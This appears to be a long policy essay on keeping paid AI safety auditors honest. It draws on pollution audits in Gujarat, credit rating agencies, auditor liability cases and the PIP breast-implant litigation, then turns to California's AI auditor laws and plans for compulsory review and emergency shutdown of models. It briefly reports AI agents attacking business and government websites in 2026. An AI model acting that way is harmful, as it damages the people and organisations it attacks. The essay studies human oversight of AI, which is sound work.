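A large credit rating agency would be foolish to risk its whole business for one company's fee. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, which comes to at most $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Its rival Moody's had revenues of $2.26 billion in 2007.

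But the chance of exposure matters as well as the size of the business. Suppose the auditor in the invented example would also lose $200 million in future fees from other clients if investigators traced an accident to its mistake. That adds only $1 million to the expected cost of passing the unsafe model, because the chance of exposure is still 0.5%. The total is $1.5 million, well below the $4 million cost of an honest verdict. The auditor would need $700 million in future fees from other clients before protecting its reputation was worth the cost of an honest verdict.

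Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested the reputation argument in another way. If agencies are honest to protect their future profits, they should become less careful when a competitor reduces those profits. Fitch, a much smaller competitor, grew quickly after a merger in 1997. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn to compare industries.

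Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in the interest that bonds paid. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the calculation, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade when Fitch's share was low, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

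Shopping for ratings is not a good explanation for why the ratings became more generous. S&P and Moody's rated practically every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't avoid a rating by withholding its fee. This suggests that taking away a client's choice of reviewer is not enough to prevent leniency if the client still decides whether to pay.

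The biggest doubt is whether something else about these industries both attracted Fitch and changed the ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities. For example, they found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch's share was high, so Fitch doesn't seem to have grown mainly in industries that were hard to judge. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) later reopened the question of what else might explain the link.

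Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share. In the same study, pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved the work of equity analysts, who forecast company earnings and share prices. Investors can check an analyst's short-term forecast quickly, whereas an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it falls due.

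Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison of ratings from 1997 to 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Even in Gujarat, some auditors did good work under the old system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, find that these auditors seem to have earned more, though the estimates are imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. They suggest that good auditors survived by using their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator. If so, reputation is less reassuring, because an auditor can build a good name and then sell the use of it.

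*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, defends the agencies more strongly. In its model, reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments whoever pays for them. The paper attributes distorted ratings more to governments, which built ratings into financial rules, such as those on how much capital a bank must hold. A high rating then brings legal benefits, so a borrower wants one even if investors do not believe it. Similarly, if an AI certificate gave its holder legal protection, a developer could want it whether or not anyone trusted the certifier.

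I think the defence is partly right. Reputation probably explains why S&P raised its ratings by only a fraction of a category when it had strong reasons to please issuers, while Gujarat's auditors, who charged little and worked mostly out of public view, made up readings. But reputation did not keep reviewers strict when it took years before mistakes were discovered.

### From factories and bonds to AI models

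We have no comparable measurements of leniency among AI reviewers. AI evaluators are probably less lenient than the Gujarat auditors, because their staff are often researchers who publish their methods and care what other researchers think. METR, for example, criticized Anthropic's survey. But METR took no fee for that review, so its criticism is weak evidence of how a paid auditor would behave.

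Because there are few developers, each one is more important to its auditor. An AI auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while a rating agency with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm.

The shortage of reviewers has the opposite effect. A developer that wants a credible review and has only two qualified firms to choose from cannot easily punish either for being strict. Strictness therefore adds less to a reviewer's chance of losing the client than the 40 percentage points in the invented example. However, a developer can often respond to a strict reviewer without hiring another. It can skip the review where the law doesn't require one, or give the reviewer less time next year. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

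Brundage and colleagues also want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that quality could fall if developers continue to choose and pay their auditors. Each new auditor gives developers another one to switch to and reduces the profits that a good reputation protects. If someone else assigned the auditors, having more of them would do much less harm and would make assignments harder to predict.

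Random assignment is more difficult with few reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If an AI review needs expertise in biological weapons, excluding experts with financial ties to the developer may leave only one or two eligible reviewers. The developer could guess who would be assigned and offer them other work beforehand.

To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a friendly auditor. Assignments might also have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor has to spend a lot of time learning a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier AI developer certainly would.

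Central payment should be easier to copy. A common fund would need $3 million to $6 million for ten basic audits a year, at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. Developers could pay into it without deciding who receives the money. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the results can stop paying, and the auditors will know this.

Charging the people who rely on the reviews would be harder, because anyone who buys a report can share it with the others. Becker and Milbourn cite an observation that rating agencies stopped charging investors around when cheap photocopying spread.

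Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but two honest AI reviewers may get different results from the same model, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A second reviewer's disagreement would therefore not prove that the first had been lenient, and penalizing every disagreement would encourage reviewers to copy one another.

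Repeat checks would work best on narrow claims. A second team could re-run a test, try the same attacks on a safeguard, or confirm that the reviewer tested the version the company released. In one respect this is easier than checking a factory, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. There are also so few frontier models that the second team might check most reviews instead of a fifth of them.

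Reputation also gives reviewers more reason to be accurate about narrow claims than about broad ones. An auditor that says a safeguard resists attack is embarrassed if users break it within a week. But when an auditor says that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it may be wrong by a factor of 100 and never find out, so reputation will do least to keep reviewers honest about the gravest risks.

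Supporters of licensed verifiers say the government could revoke the licence of anyone who grades too gently. Weil, who would rather give the job to insurers, objects that the government would need a public body expert enough to check the verifiers' judgments, and that with such a body it would have much less need of verifiers. Evidence from Gujarat supports part of his objection, since the regulator there could already strike off dishonest auditors and still received false readings. But correcting this did not require redoing all the auditors' work, because the researchers in the experiment hired outside engineers to repeat only a sample of it. An AI regulator might do the same if it could find engineers who don't also work for the developers.

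More honest reviews will not necessarily make AI safer. In Gujarat, the plants that were only moderately over the limit did not clean up, even though the regulator now had more accurate reports, because it rarely punished violations of that size. A developer may similarly ignore an accurate report that its safeguards are weak if neither a regulator nor its customers will act on it.

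## Can an auditor be made to pay for a wrong report?

An auditor has less reason to be lenient if a wrong report will cost it money. A court can impose that cost after an accident, a contract can set it in advance, or a government can take away the auditor's licence. For someone harmed by a badly reviewed AI model, these routes differ in what has to be proved and who gets the money.

| How the auditor loses | What someone must prove | Who collects |
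|---|---|---|
| The client sues for negligence | The auditor was careless, and careful work would have spared the client a loss | The developer |
| An outsider sues over a careless report | Under the most common US rule, the auditor meant to influence the outsider's decision, and the outsider relied on the report | The lender, investor or customer who relied on it |
| An outsider sues for fraud | The auditor knew the report was false, or claimed knowledge it did not have | Anyone the auditor could expect to rely on the report |
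| The auditor breaks a warranty | The promised result did not occur | Whoever holds the warranty, usually the client |
| The auditor forfeits a bond | The event named in the bond occurred | Whoever the bond names, such as a fund for victims |
| The government withdraws a licence | The auditor broke the licensing rules | Nobody |
| The auditor sold insurance with the audit | The developer owes damages that the policy covers | The victim, up to the policy limit |

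The developer that hired the auditor has the easiest legal case but little reason to sue. If it wanted a favourable report and got one, it loses nothing until it has to pay someone damages. It would then have to show that it would have delayed the release if the report had been stricter. The contract may also cap what the auditor owes. The threat of a lawsuit therefore comes largely from outsiders.

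### Why US courts protect auditors from strangers

In the leading American case, the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified in 1924 that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth just over $1 million. It supplied 32 copies of the certificate for the company to show to banks and others. The company was actually insolvent. An employee had added more than $706,000 of invented sales to the ledger, and the 17 invoices for those sales had no shipping numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate to make loans, lost money when Stern went bankrupt, and won a jury verdict of $187,576.

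In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but he rejected the negligence claim because the accountants did not know who would use the certificate or for how much money. Allowing the claim could make accountants liable for a single slip "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans hired weighers to certify the weight for one buyer. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake because informing him was the whole purpose of the job.

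Cardozo still allowed auditors to be sued for fraud. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. If nobody had checked, a jury could call that fraud, so he ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. An AI auditor would run a similar risk if it certified, without checking, that the model it tested was the released version.

California's Supreme Court reached a similar result 61 years later, in a case about Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable computer. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts for 1982 that showed a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert said that the company had lost more than $3 million and that the audit had more than 40 faults. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and wanted to warn Osborne's board about the company's weak controls, but his superiors did not. Osborne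 went bankrupt in 1983. A jury found no fraud but awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

Chief Justice Lucas (1992) overturned the award in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, with two of the seven judges dissenting. Under his ruling, only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor intended to influence their transaction, for example because the client had said it needed the audit to get a $50,000 loan. Anyone else who foreseeably relies on the report must prove intentional fraud.

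Lucas thought that wider liability would be out of proportion to an auditor's fault. The client prepares the accounts and decides who sees the report, but when the client goes bankrupt, the auditor is the only defendant left with money. This concern is fair for auditors of small AI companies but weaker for auditors of the largest developers, which could pay most claims themselves.

Lucas also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by checking the accounts, commissioning their own audit or asking for better terms. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent had no chance to do any of this. It probably never read the auditor's report either, so it cannot show that it relied on the report, even though it suffered the harm the audit was meant to prevent.

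But both cases were about lost money. Cardozo noted that a manufacturer who carelessly makes a dangerous product can already owe damages to strangers injured by the product, and he distinguished this physical danger from the danger of careless words. An AI safety report consists of words, but a mistake in it could lead to physical injury. The courts did not decide in these cases whether an injured bystander could sue the auditor.

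### The breast-implant cases

European courts have faced a similar question about a safety certifier. To sell breast implants in the European Union, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a government. It chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled many implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The company went into liquidation that month, so the women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV.

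Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the implants or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that the implants might not meet the rules. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensating them to national law.

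A certifier under this rule might prefer not to notice evidence. TÜV argued that only facts it knew could count as warning signs, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, upheld the finding of fault in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's auditors had inspected PIP's purchasing department. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The court called such a mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

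TÜV had a reasonable defence. It said that spotting the mismatch would have required an auditor to pick out the orders for one gel from many materials, then adjust for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' between 2002 and 2007.

The women had to show that TÜV's mistake had caused their harm, but not that they had relied on the certificate. Lenders in the United States usually do have to show reliance. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001. The fraud only began in late 2002, and the appeal court itself said TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation overturned the ruling on the April 2001 start date because it was contradictory.

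Claimants also had to prove that they had received an implant covered by TÜV's certificate. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) accepted 13,456 claims, with a provisional payment of €3,000 each, and rejected 6,205 because they lacked this proof.

The litigation was slow. In 2013, a court in Toulon first ordered TÜV to pay about 1,700 women. TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time an appeal court cleared it in 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The women would have had to repay the money, but the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors found the gel, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por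 implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). The women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years, EFE reports.

The French cases show that courts can make a safety certifier compensate people who were not its clients. They give less reason to expect deterrence, because an AI auditor deciding how thorough to be this year may not worry much about a judgment in 2042.

### Agreeing on the loss in advance

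Under a warranty, the auditor promises a result and pays if it does not occur, whether or not the auditor was careless. Munich Re sells a similar policy that pays if an AI model falls below an agreed level of accuracy, according to insurance consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. This suits error rates that both sides can measure. But an auditor couldn't credibly warrant that a model will never cause a catastrophe, because it couldn't pay for the damage if it were wrong. Bystanders usually couldn't collect on a warranty, because, as Cardozo noted, members of the public can enforce such a promise only if it shows an intention to compensate them directly.

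With a bond, the auditor sets money aside in advance and forfeits it if a named event occurs. That event could be a second team finding the report wrong, so the auditor could lose the bond within weeks, before anyone is hurt. For the hypothetical auditor with $10 million in future fees at stake, a penalty of about $17.5 million was enough to deter a wrong pass if a second team repeated one review in five. A bond of that size would guarantee that the auditor could pay the penalty. Like the repeat checks, the bond should cover only narrow statements, such as which version of the model the auditor tested.

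The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) audits an AI system by running thousands of simulated attacks on it, certifies it and then offers insurance for it. Proeve objects that when the evaluator is also the insurer, its data are no longer independent. Another insurer, Beazley, backs the policy, so how much AIUC loses from a bad certificate depends on its contract with Beazley.

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed combining audits with insurance. Under his scheme, called financial statement insurance, a company buys a policy that pays investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer examines the company, offers a premium and a maximum payout, and then chooses and pays the auditor. The cover takes effect on those terms only if the auditor approves the accounts. The company publishes the premium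 and the maximum payout, so investors can treat an unusually expensive policy as a warning. To collect, investors must show that false accounts caused their loss, but they need not prove that the auditor was careless.

The scheme removes the client's power to choose a lenient auditor. Critics can reply that an insurer also saves money by disputing valid claims, and that a large fraud could exceed the maximum payout. Investors would still have to argue about how much of a fall in the share price the false accounts caused. An insurer eager for business might also tell its auditors to check less thoroughly. The scheme is still a proposal, so nobody knows how serious these problems would be.

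Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which the insurer could hire an independent evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. For catastrophes too large for the insurer to cover, Weil wants it to disclose its risk assessments and be liable for false assessments. That liability would have to take effect before the catastrophe, because an insurer bankrupted by the catastrophe could not pay damages for a false assessment.

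### Could AI evaluators survive being sued?

In the breast-implant cases, a 2023 ruling awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 people whose claims the Aix court accepted received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million. TÜV is a large company, but a small AI evaluator could not pay damages on that scale, and most victims would get nothing from it.

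Evaluators could carry professional liability insurance, which pays clients or outsiders who win claims over an evaluator's mistakes, up to the policy limit. But this cover would give evaluators less reason to be careful unless the insurer checked their work.

Lawmakers could also cap the damages. US securities law already limits what an auditor owes when it certifies part of the document a company files to sell shares. Lucas explains that buyers can sue without proving fraud, but that the damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering and the auditor is not liable if it proves that it investigated reasonably. A similar cap could let an AI auditor know its maximum loss before it took the job, and victims could seek the rest from the developer.

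Even limited liability might drive some evaluators away. Lucas feared that auditors would avoid young industries, where clients often fail and investors sue the auditor however careful it was. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care only if careful auditors are less likely to lose. New Jersey's Supreme Court had earlier predicted that liability would instead make auditors stricter and that clients would bear much of the cost. Lucas said nobody had shown him data to support this, but he had none of his own either. There are so few qualified AI evaluators that losing even two or three would be serious.

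Auditors who stay might write reports too cautious to be useful, or avoid looking for problems. Proeve describes this temptation in cyber insurance. An insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing may face a claim, so it may prefer not to look.

I think the best reply is to treat facts and opinions differently, as Cardozo did. An AI auditor could be fully liable for false statements about which model it tested, what tests it ran and what it found. It would be liable for its opinion about the remaining risk only if it did not honestly believe that opinion or had no serious basis for it. It could then give a frank opinion without risking the firm's survival. To stop auditors from avoiding awkward questions, the standard would also have to list tests that they cannot skip.

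The hardest objection to making auditors pay is that it is difficult to prove a wrong report caused the harm. Suppose an auditor approves a model in March, the developer connects it to a new tool in May, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital in July. The hospital must show that the weakness already existed in March, that a careful auditor would have found it, that the developer would have fixed it or delayed the release, and that the attack depended on that weakness. If the hospital has an 80% chance of proving each point, and the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of proving all four.

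If the developer saves an exact copy of the tested model and the auditor keeps its test results, an expert can later repeat the tests and check whether the model had the weakness. It is harder to prove what the developer would have done if the report had been unfavorable. The hospital would have a better case if the developer had promised, before the review began, that specific results would stop the release.

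## Who must be reviewed, and who picks the reviewer, under current rules?

California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), so the state's rules matter to much of the industry. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

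A separate California law, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California does not require audits of models that might help someone build a weapon.

State officials recommended in November 2026 that California make review of advanced models compulsory. The table compares that plan with the two laws.

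| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Independent verification organisation (SB 813) | State plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; registry due by 1 December 2027 | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Recommendation only |
| Who gets a review? | Any company that wants, or under another law needs, an audit of its compliance with state law | Any company that chooses to hire an IVO | At least the major developers of advanced models |
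| Is review compulsory? | Not under this law | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who picks and pays the reviewer? | The company | The company, at market rates | State officials might pick; companies would pay |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | No financial ties that would impair judgment, no auditing one's own work, no job talks with the client during the audit | No pay that depends on the result, no dependence on the client's management | Reviewers must stay independent to keep their licence |
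| Who sees the findings? | The company | The company; the state gets a yearly account of the IVO's methods and funding | State regulators, without redactions |
| Penalty for a poor review | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Loss of IVO status, plus the AB 1405 penalties where that law applies | Loss of licence |

### California's two kinds of auditor

The first law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), covers anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications and the laws it audits against, and describes its methods. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it.

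The definition may leave out much of what METR and similar groups do. SB 53, a California law that took effect in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Checking whether a company has followed its framework would probably be a covered audit, but testing whether a model can help make a pathogen might not be, if the test is unrelated to compliance with a state law.

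SB 813 adds a more selective tier. The agency will designate some auditors as IVOs after considering their expertise, methods and independence. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO could lose this status on grounds that include failing to follow appropriate standards, misleading the agency, keeping poor records and having weak cybersecurity.

Because developers don't have to use an IVO, losing IVO status costs an auditor money only if clients prefer IVOs to other auditors. An auditor that lost the status could apparently keep working as an ordinary registered auditor, unless the agency also removed it from the registry.

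Sources give different start dates for the registry because the date has moved twice. Early drafts of AB 1405 would have opened it on 1 January 2027. The enacted law gives the agency until 1 January 2029, but in an executive order of 18 September 2026, Newsom told the agency to open it by 1 December 2027. The order also moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It doesn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory, so for 13 months registration will be voluntary for auditors.

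### Does an audit protect the developer in court?

Early versions of SB 813 offered developers a larger reward for submitting to review. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises a version in which certification might have protected a developer from civil claims over its model. A later version, which the non-profit Fathom sponsored and California Assembly staff analysed, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a tougher one for safety. Lawmakers passed the bill without the commission or the protection from civil claims, so commentary that calls SB 813 a liability shield is out of date.

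Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a state-recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury that it had an audit, but the jury can still find it liable. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so even a developer whose audit went badly might try to use it. The injured party would then want to see the report. For covered audits, AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report for at least 10 years.

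Dropping the shield may keep developers from buying certificates that nobody believes, but it also gives them much less reason to hire an IVO at all. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

### How far do the conflict-of-interest rules reach?

AB 1405 and SB 813 both let the developer choose and pay its own auditor. AB 1405 does not treat reasonable payment by itself as a conflict of interest. SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the client market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

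That condition stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report. It doesn't remove the reviewer's fear of losing future fees, because the developer can hire someone else next year without breaking any promise about payment.

Lawmakers also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An early draft of AB 1405 barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit. It is stricter about moves in the other direction, requiring anyone who had material responsibility for a system at the developer to wait 12 months before auditing it.

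The rules on disclosure may matter more. An auditor must tell the client about any important gaps in the evidence or access it received, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. If a developer refuses to hand over a document, the auditor must record the gap in the report, but the developer may be the only one who receives it.

Because the agency doesn't routinely receive the reports, it will probably have to learn about lenient audits from insiders. AB 1405 creates a way to report misconduct and forbids auditors to punish employees who use it. If the agency finds a violation, it must notify the auditor and give it a chance to fix the problem or contest being removed. The law itself sets no fine. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

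### California's plan for compulsory review

Newsom's order also asked officials to study four stronger measures by 16 November 2026: placing IVOs inside developers' labs, having outsiders verify the safety documents developers file, requiring a way to shut down frontier models, and expanding the kinds of incidents developers must report.

The officials delivered their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the news agency Anadolu, dates it to 16 November. Newsom announced the report two days later.

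According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. UA.News reports that licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Giving regulators the findings would fix the largest weakness in AB 1405, which is that a developer can keep a bad report to itself.

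Sources differ on who would have to comply. The governor's office refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. A rule covering every start-up would need far more reviewers than one covering only frontier companies.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the officials also want California to consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies no longer hire their own auditors. It quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them.

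Limiting payment would not relieve this pressure on METR, which works unpaid but depends on developers for access. Having the state assign reviewers would help if the law also guaranteed them access to the model and the company's records. Assignment alone might still achieve little, since the Gujarat researchers thought that assignment, payment and repeat checks depended on one another.

CalMatters also describes a proposed surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would support CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make review more expensive, which would give developers a reason to buy less of it unless the law fixes what each review must cover.

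The most forceful proposal would allow a model to be halted immediately, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force in the meantime. An auditor's warning could provide that evidence, so a developer would have even more reason to press the reviewer for softer wording. This strengthens the case for letting the state choose the reviewer.

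Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so the state could find out sooner when a model that passed its review has gone wrong.

None of these proposals is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

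### What developers have promised without a law

Most outside review of frontier models currently depends on what developers agree to. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to evaluation by independent third parties after AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026. METR's researchers then moved into Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

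An evaluator who works in a developer's office is more likely to notice an undisclosed model or an ignored safety rule than one who sends prompts from outside. But working beside the developer's staff every day can make it harder for the evaluator to embarrass them. The developer also chose the evaluator, and California law does not stop the developer from letting the arrangement lapse.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

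A voluntary audit could still have financial consequences if its findings reach the board. Directors who ignored a written warning would find it harder to defend themselves if shareholders later sued them. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance against such lawsuits, and an insurer that learned of the warning might raise the premium or refuse to renew. But the insurer would learn of it only by asking for the findings, and a company that expected such a request might prefer an auditor who wrote less down.

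Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The code exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers that search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and the developer picks the evaluator.

### Private verifiers or government inspectors?

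Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of four outside experts who advised on California's November report. She has long argued for a market in regulation, in which the government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators. SB 813 includes licensed private bodies but doesn't require companies to hire one. The November plan would add that requirement.

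Supporters of this model expect private verifiers to hire scarce experts more easily than a government department can, and to change their tests without waiting for a new law. The companies being reviewed would pay, rather than taxpayers. Competition could also lead verifiers to find cheaper and better tests. But competition would reward better tests only if the government could distinguish them from easier ones. Otherwise developers would choose the easier ones, as Weil warns.

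The policy analyst Dean Ball favours a voluntary scheme, close to the early version of SB 813, in which developers that submit to private oversight get protection from some lawsuits. This gives developers a strong reason to take part, but it also takes compensation away from some victims, who would depend even more on the verifier having reviewed the developer properly.

The case for direct government review is that government inspectors do not depend on developers for business. The law can let them demand documents and enter offices. They can also compare all the developers with one another and use secret intelligence about weapons that the government could not share with a private firm.

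Government testers can depend on developers' goodwill as much as private ones do. The British and American institutes are publicly funded, but they got no more than a week with Claude Opus 4.6. They would need a legal right to access to be sure of more time, and the law could give private reviewers the same right.

Government inspectors also answer to politicians, whose aims can conflict with thorough review. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's focus on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation it considers burdensome. An inspector working for such an administration might find it hard to delay an American model, even though no developer pays the inspector's salary.

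A licensing system would also need some government experts to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests, and unredacted findings would make that easier. The government could itself run all the tests that depend on secret information, for example about biological weapons.

### Are there enough good reviewers?

Industry groups object that California is licensing a profession that barely exists. BSA, which represents software companies, argued against SB 813, saying officials should first establish where independent verification is necessary. It fears that a state licence would favour particular testing methods before they have matured, and that customers would come to expect an IVO's approval even where another check would work better. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against a draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness told a legislative committee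 that auditors lack objective standards, and that a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

The Chamber has a point about the registry. The enacted law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but such standards are mostly unavailable for frontier AI. A careless firm could fill in the forms, pay the fee and advertise its registration number just as a careful firm would. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may not read it.

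Many reviewers agree that standards are missing but want the state to encourage them now. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Some rules, such as a ban on paying for a favourable result, also make sense however crude the tests are.

SB 813 requires the agency to convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, and competitors have some reason to expose one another's weaknesses. But the engineers may also agree on standards that all their employers can easily meet, so the public depends on the safety experts to object.

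A second worry is duplication, since a developer might face separate audits for California, Europe and a large customer that cover much of the same ground. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits where practicable if they meet its requirements. This would save money and free reviewers for other work. But if every government accepted the same report, any mistake in it would affect them all, so a regulator would still need to check the report's evidence before relying on it.

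The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. If California required continuous review next year, a few small organisations would have to cover every frontier developer from training to deployment. Developers might wait months for a reviewer, or get a rushed review that satisfied the law and found little.

The EU code avoids the delay by excusing a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. But qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for the newest and most specialised risks, so this exception may apply most often where outside review would be most useful. California could instead phase in the duty, starting with the few companies closest to the frontier.

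## When does an insurer profit from checking carefully?

A liability insurer has a reason to check a developer even where no law requires a review, because it pays part of the cost if something goes wrong. How carefully it checks depends on the size of its share.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and the courts would hold it liable for the full amount. Its insurer would pay at most $500 million, the policy limit. A thorough review would uncover a flaw, and fixing it would cut the yearly chance of harm to 0.5%.

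The review cuts the insurer's average claims from $5 million a year to $2.5 million, saving it $2.5 million a year. It cuts society's average loss from $100 million a year to $50 million, saving $50 million a year. If the review cost $4 million, society would save far more than that, but an insurer considering only one year of savings would not pay for it.

When the harm is larger than the policy can cover,

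insurer's yearly saving = cut in the chance of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × policy limit × share of the policy the insurer keeps.

The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so if an accident would cause $100 billion in damage, the review would be worth $500 million a year to society but still only $2.5 million a year to the insurer.

### What would make the insurer spend more?

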